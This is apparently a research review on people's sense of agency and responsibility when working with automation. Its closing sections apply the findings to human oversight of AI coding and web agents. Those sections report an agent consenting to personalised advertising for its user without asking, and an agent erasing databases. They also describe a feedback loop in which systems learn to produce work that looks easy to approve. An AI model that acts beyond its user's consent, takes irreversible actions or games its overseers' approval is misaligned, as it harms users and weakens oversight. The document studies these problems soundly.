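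They underestimated it by an average of 159 milliseconds with the least reliable system and 127 with the most reliable one. Reliability mattered only when the computer showed its confidence, in which case the averages were 184 and 121 milliseconds. The researchers interpret this as a greater sense of agency with a less reliable system, because people have to put more effort into a task when they cannot depend on the help.

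But binding might then measure effort rather than agency. When the computer did not show its confidence, participants underestimated the delay by 156 milliseconds when it chose the key they pressed and by 121 milliseconds when they chose it themselves. If binding measured agency, people would have felt more agency when the computer chose for them, which is the opposite of what the cockpit experiment suggests. The researchers did not ask participants to rate their agency, because they worried that giving ratings might influence participants' opinions of the system.

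Chen and Zhang found the opposite effect of reliability when they asked participants to rate their control. In another balloon experiment, with 51 students, a warning sometimes appeared when the balloon was about halfway to bursting. Participants rated their control at 3.91 out of 7 when the warning appeared on 80% of trials, and at 3.46 when it appeared on 20%. Chen and Zhang attribute the disagreement with Vantrepotte's result to the type of error. Their system missed warnings, whereas they say Vantrepotte's gave false alarms. But Vantrepotte's system chose between left and right, so its errors were wrong choices rather than false alarms. The studies' different measures of agency are at least as likely to explain the disagreement.

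The balloon warnings also gave people more actual control. A warning after 25 pumps meant that the balloon would burst between about 45 and 56 pumps, so participants who understood it could keep pumping safely for a while. They had good reason to feel more in control when the warning usually appeared.

### Feeling control over something the machine does

Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, increased people's feeling of control without increasing their actual control. Participants watched a black circle cross a screen and pressed a key to brake it near a goal. The researchers told them that the computer would often stop the circle regardless of the key press, and it did so on 90 of the 105 trials in each block. On half of those 90 trials, the circle briefly flashed white when the participant pressed the key.

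The first experiment, with 24 people, compared these flashes with flashes at random times. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they felt they had stopped the circle themselves.

| What happened | Felt control, flashes on key press | Felt control, flashes at random |
|---|---|---|
| The computer stopped the circle, no flash | 5.82 | 5.91 |
| The computer stopped the circle, with a flash | 6.08 | 5.54 |
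| The participant stopped the circle | 6.80 | 6.89 |

The flash was unrelated to braking, but it slightly raised people's feeling of control when it followed the key press and lowered that feeling when it came at random. With another 24 people, the flash raised the control rating from 5.07 to 5.51. Replacing the flash with a white square above the circle had no significant effect. Nakashima and Kumada suggest that people who cause the flash feel in control of it and extend that feeling to the stop.

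Without a flash, people rated their control over stops they had not caused at nearly 6 out of 10, only about one point below their rating for stops they had caused. They knew that the computer was often in charge, but on a given trial the circle tended to stop near the goal shortly after they pressed the key, as they wanted.

In a third experiment, participants always stopped the circle themselves, and the flash made no difference. When the brake responded half a second after the key press, they rated their control at only 4.11, lower than participants in the other experiments who had no control over whether the circle stopped. These were different groups and may have used the scale differently, but a supervisor could plausibly feel more control when a machine acts promptly but her input has no effect than when it follows her input after a delay.

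Nakashima and Kumada also report that the flash most helped the people whose sense of agency fell most under automation (r = 0.43). Part of that correlation comes from how they calculated the two effects. They measured the effect of automation as the rating for manual stops minus the rating for automatic stops without a flash, and the effect of the flash as the rating for automatic stops with a flash minus that same rating. Anyone who happened to give low ratings to automatic stops without a flash would therefore score high on both.

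The researchers warn that an illusion of control could make people careless. They also say the flash would not help someone who only watches a machine, because it appears only in response to an action.

### Acceptance, performance and risk

Pagliari and colleagues propose that explanations make people feel more in control and therefore more willing to accept a system. The results of Le Goff and colleagues fit this proposal, but people may accept a system that announces its plans simply because they understand it better. In Vantrepotte's experiment, participants accepted the most reliable system more than the least reliable one, rating their usefulness at 67 and 45 out of 100, although binding was stronger with the least reliable system.

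Some people prefer manual control even when it takes more effort. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries who used an assistive robot. Full automation took much less effort, but average satisfaction was higher with manual control. Collier's own participants could set the assistance with a dial, which started at 50%. On two-thirds of the trials they never changed it during the task, so it is hard to tell whether they liked that level or just did not want to bother adjusting it.

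In a preprint, Chen and Zhang tried to link felt control to risky decisions. In their first experiment, 55 students inflated balloons either by pressing a key for each pump or by letting the computer pump until they stopped it. On balloons that did not burst, the students averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer. Chen and Zhang call this a reduction in risk-taking, but they did not measure agency in that experiment. Stopping the computer early is also sensible, because a person who hesitates may lose the money, whereas one who hesitates while pumping by hand keeps it.

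In the experiment that varied how the inflation started, students who felt more control let the balloon grow larger. In a statistical analysis, the sense of agency accounted for the whole effect of automation on risk-taking. However, the condition with the highest agency ratings did not differ significantly from the others in the number of pumps. Participants also rated their control after each balloon, when they already knew how much they had earned. A large payout may have made them feel more in control, as accurate tracking did for Ueda's participants.

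People likewise made more pumps when the warnings were more reliable (37.4 with the most reliable system, 32.5 with the least). The number of burst balloons did not change significantly, which suggests that people were using the information well rather than taking more risk. These results also provide little evidence about complacency in driving. Chen and Zhang cite driving research in which a high level of automation led to more dangerous behaviour.

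None of these studies shows whether a weaker sense of agency makes people worse supervisors. Nakashima and Kumada's flash changed only how much control participants felt, but they could not do better or worse because the computer determined how well the task went. Researchers could use the same flash in a task where the brake occasionally fails and the participant has to take over. If people who saw the flash noticed failures sooner, that would be evidence that the feeling of control itself improves supervision, but if they noticed failures later, the flash would have given them false confidence.

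### Pilots and volunteers

The participants in the cockpit experiment worked at an aerospace laboratory but had no particular flying expertise, and each completed only 36 trials. Zanatto recruited from a student mailing list, Chen and Zhang tested undergraduates, and the volunteers in the cursor and circle experiments were in their late teens, twenties or early thirties. Collier and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to disabled people who depend on a robot arm.

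Pagliari and colleagues cite a 1990 paper by Donald Norman as evidence that automation reduces pilots' sense of control. Norman based his argument on aviation incidents and did not measure what pilots felt at different levels of automation.

Training could change the results in either direction. A pilot who knows exactly what the autopilot will do may feel more in control of it than a novice. But a pilot who has flown the same manoeuvre by hand many times may notice sooner when the aircraft does something she would not have done, as Collier's participants noticed when the arm veered off.

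Berberian and colleagues suggested using their method to find out whether pilots feel in control of their aircraft. A repeat of the experiment with airline pilots could include a button press at every level of automation. At the fully automatic level, the press would only acknowledge a manoeuvre that the autopilot was about to start anyway. If the delay still seemed longest at that level, a missing key press could not explain the result.

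## Giving instructions to a machine and judging who was responsible

When a pilot types in a new altitude, she gives the autopilot an instruction, and it responds by moving the aircraft. This response has further effects, such as bringing the aircraft close to another one. The pilot might feel that she caused the response, its effects, both or neither. Psychologists first studied chains like this with two people, one of whom acted on the other's signal.

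### When one person sets another in motion

In *Action and perception in social contexts*, Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014) seated people in pairs and gave each person one key. The leader pressed their key whenever they liked, and a tone 100 to 600 milliseconds later signaled the follower to press the other key. At the end of each trial, one of the two estimated how long one of the intervals had lasted. Everyone played both roles.

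In the first experiment, with 28 people, leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for the interval from the leader's press to the tone and the interval from the tone to the follower's press. In the second, with 23 people, the follower's press also produced a tone. Leaders again gave shorter estimates for the first two intervals, but leaders' and followers' estimates did not differ for the interval from the follower's press to the follower's tone.

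If the shorter estimates reflect temporal binding, and binding indicates agency, leaders felt they caused their own tone and the follower's press, but not the follower's tone. Pfister and colleagues suggest that followers also felt little control over that tone. Comparing the two people's estimates cannot show this, because the difference would also be zero if both had underestimated the interval equally.

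The same problem affects the result for the follower's press. In the first experiment, people underestimated every interval except when followers were timing their own reactions. Leaders' estimates may therefore have been shorter than followers' partly because followers, who had to react quickly and then judge how long they had taken, gave unusually long ones. Three of the four comparisons that support the main result were only just significant.

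A leader who felt partly responsible for the follower's press was right, because without the leader there would have been no signal to prompt it. But the review *Social Agency as a continuum* classes the leaders' experience as vicarious agency, which it defines as wrongly attributing another person's action to oneself.

The follower in these experiments only pressed a key. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, studied orders to hurt someone. Volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim, and the commander ordered the agent to give the victim painful shocks. Agents showed less binding when they followed orders than when they chose freely. Pagliari and colleagues report that commanders also showed less agency when they gave orders than when they acted themselves. Part of this reduction could be due to movement, because commanders moved to deliver the shock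 only when they delivered it themselves.

Pagliari and colleagues infer that giving an order inevitably reduces a person's sense of responsibility. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* gives some reason to doubt this. It compared people who gave orders with people who only passed them on, and found that felt responsibility differed between the two roles but interval estimates did not. Because no participant in that comparison carried out the action directly, it can't show whether the estimates were equally low or equally high in both roles.

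### Telling a computer what to do

Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer in two online studies and analysed data from 35 and 47 people. In the first study, participants pressed a key, which caused a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved in that direction. The researchers thought this task was rather meaningless, so they made the second study a simple game. They removed the beep and replaced the square with a ghost-like character that gained or lost ten points by moving left or right.

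Each study had two conditions. In the specific condition, participants pressed an arrow key and the computer repeated their direction. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

On each trial, participants estimated one interval in the chain. People tend to underestimate long intervals more than short ones, so the researchers adjusted the errors for the interval's length. A negative score means participants judged the interval shorter than expected for its length.

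| Link in the chain | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Key press to beep | Negative | No beep |
| Beep to computer's voice | Not significantly different from zero | No beep |
| Key press to computer's voice | Not a separate interval | −42 ms |
| Computer's voice to movement | Positive | +31 ms, not significantly different from zero |

Whether participants had chosen the direction made no significant difference to these scores. In the second study, they also rated from 0 to 4 how far they had caused the character to move, and choosing the direction made a large difference to these ratings. They mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction, and mostly said they had not when they had pressed the space bar and let the computer choose at random. This was true even when the computer's choice won them points.

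These judgements were reasonable because the arrow key determined where the character went, whereas the space bar determined only when it moved. The ratings reflected this difference in actual control, but the interval estimates did not.

Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's response but not over the final movement, although they could still judge that they had caused the movement. The evidence about the feeling is weaker than the evidence about the judgement. To adjust for the length of the interval, the researchers fitted a line that predicted each error from that length, then analysed the part of the error it did not predict. These remainders average about zero across all the intervals, so if one link scores below zero, another has to score above zero.

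Suppose the two links were equally long, and people underestimated the first by 150 milliseconds and the second by 80. The average error is 115 milliseconds, so the adjusted errors are −35 for the first link and +35 for the second. The second link appears to show no binding, even though people underestimated it by 80 milliseconds. The researchers say the unadjusted errors gave a similar pattern. But a condition with the same voice and movement and no key press would have been a better baseline than zero.

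A more basic difference between the two links in the second study is that only the first begins with the participant's own movement. In Kong's experiments, even a forced movement produced binding, so the second study may show that people bind events to their own movements but reveal little about how far along the chain their feeling of agency extends.

Participants worked unsupervised on their own computers. The researchers asked them to avoid wireless headphones, which can delay sound, but could not check whether they complied. Didion and colleagues also caution that results from a game with simple actions may not apply to remote surgery or autonomous command systems, where instructions have serious consequences.

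They recommend that designers add "friction", such as a prompt that makes people stop and consider their responsibility before they give an instruction. They did not test such a prompt. Like an automated system's advance messages, the prompt would increase people's actual control only if it let them change or cancel the instruction.

### Sharing the controls with a machine

Sometimes a person and a machine act at the same time. Psychologists call the sense of having done something with a partner "we-agency". The idea comes partly from Obhi and Hall's experiments, in which both partners showed binding unless one of them was a computer.

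In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) looked for this difference in a task where partners could feel each other move. They tested 46 students in 23 pairs. Each student held a motorised arm that moved a cursor towards one of two virtual buttons. When two students shared a cursor, it appeared halfway between their positions, and each felt a pull towards it. At other times, they moved the cursor alone or shared it with a computer. Pressing a button caused a tone after 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds, and the students estimated the delay. The last column below averages their mean estimates for the three delays.

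| Who moved the cursor | Felt agency (−3 to +3) | Average estimate of the delay (really 500 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | 2.57 | 495 ms |
| The student and a computer | −2.24 | 488 ms |
| The student and another student | 0.24 | 518 ms |

Felt agency ranged from near the top of the scale to near the bottom, but average estimates of the delay did not differ significantly. Woolford and Suzuki take this to mean that binding depends on how predictable the movement and its effect are. Their training procedure might also explain the result. Before every block after the first, students did three trials alone and learned the true delay each time. Their solo estimates were almost exactly right, so the feedback may have corrected any shortening of the perceived delay, leaving none for a partner to weaken.

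The computer picked a button at random, never changed its choice, and pulled the student's arm towards the button slightly faster than people usually move, so the student had very little actual control. A human partner who behaved the same way might have received a similar rating. The low ratings with the computer therefore do not show that people feel less agency just because their partner is a machine.

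When paired with another student, most people clearly felt either that they had pressed the button intentionally or that they had not. One partner consistently moved first in 17 of 22 pairs, and when only one partner felt agency, it was usually the one who led. Students who felt agency also gave shorter estimates, relative to their solo estimates, than those who did not. So even though partners shared the cursor equally, often only one of them felt "I did it." But the students were asked about pressing the button intentionally, and someone could answer "no" and still feel that the pair had done it together.

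Beliefs about the partner seem to matter less than how it moves. Woolford and Suzuki describe an earlier experiment in which people shared controls with either a real person or a computer they believed was a person. Binding was weaker in those who shared with the computer. Other studies they cite found that human-like movements or traits did not significantly change binding with an artificial partner, although describing the partner as intentional could affect the feeling of shared agency.

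According to Wegner's theory, people should feel less agency when they treat a machine as an agent, because the machine becomes a more plausible alternative cause. The evidence does not clearly support this. In Sahaï's experiments, people felt more agency when they worked with a humanoid robot than with a bare servomotor, although the robot looks more like an agent. People may be able to credit a partner with agency without feeling less of it themselves.

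### Calculating a person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to calculate how much people actually contribute to an outcome, whereas ratings show how much they think they contributed. They separate role responsibility, the duties an organisation gives a person, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the outcome. An organisation can give someone the final decision even when the machine's information practically settles it, which leaves that person with a great deal of role responsibility but little causal responsibility.

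The measure uses entropy, the amount of uncertainty about an event in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. Let *Y* be the machine's recommendation and *Z* the action that follows. The person's share is:

Share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z), where H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the recommendation, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The share is therefore the fraction of the uncertainty that the machine's information does not remove. It is 0 if the action can always be predicted from the recommendation, and 1 if the recommendation does not help predict the action at all. In the general version, *Y* includes everything that the machine senses, infers and selects.

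The numerator can also be written as H(Z, Y) − H(Y), where H(Z, Y) is the joint entropy of the action and the recommendation. The pair's later article on their experiments, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), misprints this formula by subtracting the entropy of the person's choice instead of that of the recommendation, which is correct only when the two entropies are equal.

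Suppose that a machine recommends "approve" half the time and "reject" the other half, and that a supervisor follows either recommendation 95% of the time. She approves half of all cases (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5), so H(Z) is 1 bit. Then:

H(Z | Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286 bits

Share = 0.286 / 1 ≈ 0.29

She departs from the recommendation in only one case in twenty, but her share is 29%. The measure gives rare departures this much weight because their timing cannot be predicted from the recommendation. The next table repeats the calculation for other supervisors.

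| How often she follows the recommendation | Her share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |
| Never | 0 |

The first and last rows show the limits of the measure. A supervisor who ignores the machine and tosses a coin has a share of 1. One who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends has a share of 0, because her action can still be predicted perfectly from the recommendation. The share measures how independent the action is of the machine, not whether the person decided well.

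It also leaves out a veto that the person never uses. A supervisor who carefully checks every recommendation, finds them all right, and approves them has a share of 0. So does someone who approves everything without reading it, although only the first would have stopped a bad recommendation.

Douer and Meyer intend the share as an average over many decisions, to help designers and regulators compare systems. For a single event, they describe an older model in which a person's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the person's action to make a difference. If the car would have stopped behind the van without the driver's help, only the car's braking would have to change for her press to matter, so *N* is 1 and she is half responsible. If only her press stopped the car, *N* is 0 and she is fully responsible.

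The entropy model assumes that the person and the machine behave consistently over time, and it leaves out timing. Douer and Meyer apply it to a weapon that selects targets, and treat two arrangements as equivalent. In one, the weapon fires only if the operator approves. In the other, it fires unless the operator stops it. The operator makes the final decision in both, so the operator's calculated share of responsibility is the same. In practice, if the operator is slow or distracted, the weapon does not fire in the first arrangement but does in the second.

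The measure also works poorly when a person gives instructions to a machine. In Didion's specific condition, the computer's spoken command always matched the movement that followed. If the command counts as the machine's information, it accounts for the whole movement, so the participant's share is 0 even though she chose the direction. The calculation works when a person decides after receiving information from a machine, but if she instructs the machine first, it would have to exclude any information the machine got from her.

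### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer tested the measure with 60 students who played quality inspectors. On each trial, the student saw an item, shown as a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how a computer had classified the item, and the student then accepted or rejected it. Students lost more points for accepting a defective item than for rejecting an intact one.

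The researchers controlled how accurately the students could classify items by changing how much the lengths overlapped. Working alone, a less accurate student or computer could classify about 69% of items correctly, and a more accurate one about 87%. Every student worked with both kinds of computer.

The predicted share below is calculated as if students made the best possible use of the light. The measured share is calculated from their actual choices. The felt share is their average agreement with three statements about how much they, rather than the computer, had contributed.

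| Student | Computer | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt share (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

In a second experiment, 30 less accurate students worked with two accurate computers. One was the same as before, and the measured share with it was 43%, again far above the predicted 12%. The other computer was just as good at telling the two kinds of item apart, but its designers had made avoiding missed defects a much higher priority than avoiding false alarms. It caught nearly all the defects but also flagged 65% of the intact items, so only about half of its red lights were right. With this computer, the predicted share rose to 73% and the measured share to 85%. A person's share therefore depends both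 on how accurate the machine is and on whether it is set to weigh errors the same way the person does.

Across the six conditions, the predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. This figure overstates how accurate the predictions were, because a correlation shows only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The model correctly predicted which conditions would give people a larger share, but it was wrong by more than 30 percentage points when a less accurate student worked with an accurate computer that weighed errors the same way the student did.

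Douer and Meyer explain that these students overestimated their own ability and trusted the light too little. They were less accurate than the computer alone and would have scored better by following the light every time. They contributed more to the result by overruling a computer that was usually right, so designers should not assume that a larger human contribution improves the result.

Felt share closely followed measured share, and their averages across the six conditions had a correlation of 0.94. But two of the three statements asked how much students had used or relied on the light, which is almost what measured share calculates. The match shows that people know roughly how much they followed a machine. In a further analysis, students' sense of their own contribution was more closely linked to how good they thought the computer was than to their actual contribution. They rated their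 contribution and the computer at the same time, so one rating may have influenced the other.

The task was simple, and students learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas supervisors often find out much later or never. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a separate demonstration of the model, also covered only a simple automation and one type of failure.

Only one statement in the questionnaire used the word "responsible". Students rated whether another person who used the same computer would remain responsible for the classification. When less accurate students had worked with the accurate computer, they rated their own contribution at 2.5 out of 7 and the other person's responsibility at 4.3. Douer and Meyer put the two sets of ratings on a common scale before comparing them, which removed this gap, and concluded that people judge others much as they judge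 themselves. The different wording may explain some of the gap, but the original ratings are what we would expect from people who think the machine did most of the classifying and still hold its user responsible.

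## Which findings carry over to the supervision of AI agents

In Douer and Meyer's study, students classified one item at a time, and nothing happened to it until they had decided. An AI agent can take dozens of actions between human decisions. Much of the evidence about supervising agents comes from programmers, who already hand whole tasks to coding agents. A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands and tests the result, and may finish before its user has looked at any of this.

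### What the supervisor of an agent does

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found that they oversaw agents at four points. Before assigning work, the developers wrote standing instructions and ruled out certain actions. One kept a list of places where the agent must never delete anything. They then worked out a plan with the agent, often splitting a large task into small ones. While the agent worked, they could watch its log and interrupt it. When it finished, they reviewed the code and tested it.

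These developers rarely watched an agent work, because their tasks were small enough that it soon finished and correcting it halfway seldom helped. One developer found that a redirected agent did not get back on track, and would instead stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, so some of these habits may be specific to that company.

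Developers did most of their oversight at the end and found ways to shorten it. Many treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. A few were stricter, including one who read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to know how the code worked.

Permission requests let the supervisor make decisions while the agent works. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before every file change and every shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system). Users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second problem, approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved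 93% of requests, according to Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion*, which reports Anthropic's figures.

Anthropic has since moved away from asking users for permission. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that an automated check would review each action, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. Some developers had already turned off all permission requests, a practice Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the automated check to most of its Claude apps.

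Experienced users give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports an analysis of millions of interactions. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the research, *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*.

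One interpretation is that experienced users stop checking every action and intervene when something looks wrong. But the interruption rate could also rise without people objecting more often, because users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, while those who have switched to automatic approval have to interrupt it. The figures don't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments.

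### How programmers miss an agent's mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether programmers catch an agent's mistakes. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some had stopped checking the AI's output and noticed only afterwards that they had. One realised this when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

In the experiment, 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent put its code straight into the file, so it always acted before the participant could object, but the participant could change the code before handing it over. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had an obvious defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

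Participants corrected 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The table shows how far they got.

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

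In one task, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing with a cancelled charge might not. Participants usually checked something, but in about a third of the tasks they ran only a general check, such as asking the agent to look over its own code.

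They also rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught.

Participants who corrected the defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, and spent a larger share of that time not typing. They were probably reading or thinking, although correcting a defect also takes time. A careful supervisor could therefore look idle in a log of clicks and keystrokes.

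Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an obvious failure makes people more careful, but that the effect fades quickly. However, participants corrected about 39% of silent defects when the obvious failure came later in the round. If the extra care had simply faded, the rate should have returned to about 39% rather than falling to 9%. The 9% comes from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, so chance or difficulty may explain much of the drop.

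The experiment did not measure the sense of agency. People can be confident that code works without feeling that they wrote it, so the results show that people supervised poorly, but not whether they did so because they felt less in control.

### Watching an agent use a website

Supervisors may do better when the agent is careful. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users into choices they would not otherwise make. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised an agent called Operator on the other eight.

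Tang and colleagues write that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published percentages show an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Each condition of each task had about 11 people, so one person could shift a result by about nine percentage points.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from supervision. When the researchers tested Operator alone earlier, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks. If it did the same in the supervised runs, people only had to let it continue in those tasks. In the other five, Operator stopped to ask the user, so these are a better test of the supervisor.

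| Manipulation | Avoided it working alone | Avoided it while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful setting already selected | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seemed compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |

The average across these five tasks rose from 33% to 54%. Supervisors often succeeded by ending a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This protected them even when they had not noticed the manipulation.

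Supervision also narrowed people's attention. They said they noticed no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then looked at the website again and decided the bags might be too small.

Participants described less control in interviews, but the researchers did not ask them to rate it. The participants were watching recordings. They could pause the video, let it continue to show approval, or skip the task, but they could not tell the agent to choose another product. The lack of control they described was therefore partly due to the experiment's design.

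### Consent before the user could object

In one of Tang's tests without a supervisor, an agent acted before a user could have objected. The researchers told the agent, which was based on the language model GPT-4o, to subscribe to a content creator on a page that included a misleading question about personalised advertising. The agent treated consent to the advertising as a requirement for subscribing, ticked the box and completed the task without asking for confirmation. A real user would have got the subscription they wanted, but would also have consented to personalised advertising without ever considering it.

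Operator stopped to ask its user when it faced the same kind of question. Its developer had programmed it to request confirmation before sensitive actions, so its user would have had a chance to refuse. Even a user watching the other agent closely would have had to spot the box and intervene before the click.

The damage can be much greater. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite database erasures by an agent from the software company Replit as examples of irreversible errors. But an agent's change to a file may do no harm if its user can inspect and reverse it in time. With AI agents, who acted first often matters less than whether the supervisor can respond before the consequences become permanent.

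### How the conditions differ

The next table compares the conditions of typical laboratory studies of agency with those of supervising an AI agent.

| Condition | Laboratory studies | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Milliseconds to a few seconds | Seconds to hours |
| Bodily movement | The person presses a key, or a machine moves their finger | None when the agent acts |
| Intention | A particular movement, often already chosen | A goal, with most of the steps left open |
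| Number of steps | Usually one | Often many, each affecting the next |
| Feedback | Usually immediate and clear | Often late, partial or missing |

In Claude Code, a turn is the work that follows one message from the user. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, far longer than the delays in most agency experiments. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

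The difference in intention is harder to address with a new experiment than the difference in delay. When a machine moves a finger that was about to tap, researchers can ask whether it did what the person was going to do. A programmer who asks for a billing feature usually has no intention about most of the individual lines of code, so there is no intended version to compare those lines with.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) use a philosophical distinction between proximal reasons, which concern the action at hand, such as sending this draft now, and distal reasons, which are the plans and values behind it, such as keeping unpublished work confidential. An agent that answers email could send exactly the reply its user asked for and still reveal something she would not have wanted to share. Laboratory studies of agency mostly concern proximal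 intentions, but many of an AI agent's serious mistakes may involve distal ones.

An agent is also more likely to make a mistake when a task has many steps. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of departing from what the user would want, and the steps are independent. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one departure is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Real steps are not independent, because an early mistake can affect everything after it. The user may see only the finished result, which makes it hard to find the step that caused the problem.

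### Finding by finding

The account of automation surprise, including mode errors, probably carries over because it does not depend on short delays or bodily movement. Someone who turned off permission requests last week and forgot is in much the same position as the driver who forgot his cruise control. Agents can also surprise people who know every setting. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off on a tangent.

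People probably lose track of AI agents as they do of other automation. Developers said they understood code less well when an agent had written it, and one spent quite some time working out how to change a font size. But another compared the problem to reading someone else's handwriting. Programmers also find colleagues' code harder to follow than their own, so the agent's autonomy may not be the main cause.

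People keep some sense of agency when a machine moves their finger 80 milliseconds early, but this finding probably does not carry over to AI agents. It depends on a movement that the person can feel and was already about to make. The user makes no comparable movement when an agent edits a file, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a slower agent would make its user feel more in control.

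The comparator model probably does not carry over either, since it requires a motor command. Wegner's theory fits better, since a user's instruction comes before the agent's work and often matches it. But his longest estimate of the allowable gap between thought and action was about 30 seconds, and the median turn in Claude Code is longer. A user who keeps the instruction in mind might still meet this timing condition, but none of the three agent studies tested this.

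Researchers have also not tested how well people remember what they had decided before an agent acted. The errors of 100 or 200 milliseconds in Libet's task do not matter to a user who returns after half an hour. She may make a larger error if seeing the agent's finished solution leads her to believe that she would have chosen it herself. Researchers could test this by having users write down their preferred approach beforehand, then asking them to recall it after they have seen the agent's.

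Temporal binding probably won't work as a measure for agents. Besides the long delays and the missing movement, the interval contains many other events.

The effect of automation on judgements of agency probably carries over to AI agents. People will probably claim less credit as an agent takes over more of the choices, as participants in the 2026 instruction study did when the computer picked the direction. Tang's interviews suggest the same, but neither they nor the programming studies collected agency ratings at different levels of agent autonomy, so the size of the effect is unknown.

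When an agent succeeds, people may also feel more in control than they are. In Ueda's experiment, a computer improved people's steering without their knowledge, and moderate help made them feel more in control. A coding agent's user sees working software and passing checks but cannot easily tell which parts depended on her instructions. Dissanayake's participants were highly confident, which would fit such an effect, but confidence in a result is a different judgement from feeling in control, so Ueda's finding remains untested for agents.

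Douer and Meyer's calculated share of responsibility would need changes to apply to the supervision of AI agents. Every permission request proposes the same thing, which is to go ahead, so if the calculation includes only that proposal, the request removes none of the uncertainty about the user's answer. A user who refuses one request in a thousand then has a share of 1, and so does a user who refuses half of them. To distinguish these users, the calculation would have to include the information the agent had about each action.

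### Does it matter what the supervisor feels?

Berberian and Pagliari suspect that a weaker sense of agency makes people worse supervisors. In a related argument, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI erodes the attention, critical thinking and expertise that supervision requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve work without examining it, developers train the system on those approvals, and the system learns to produce work that looks easy to approve.

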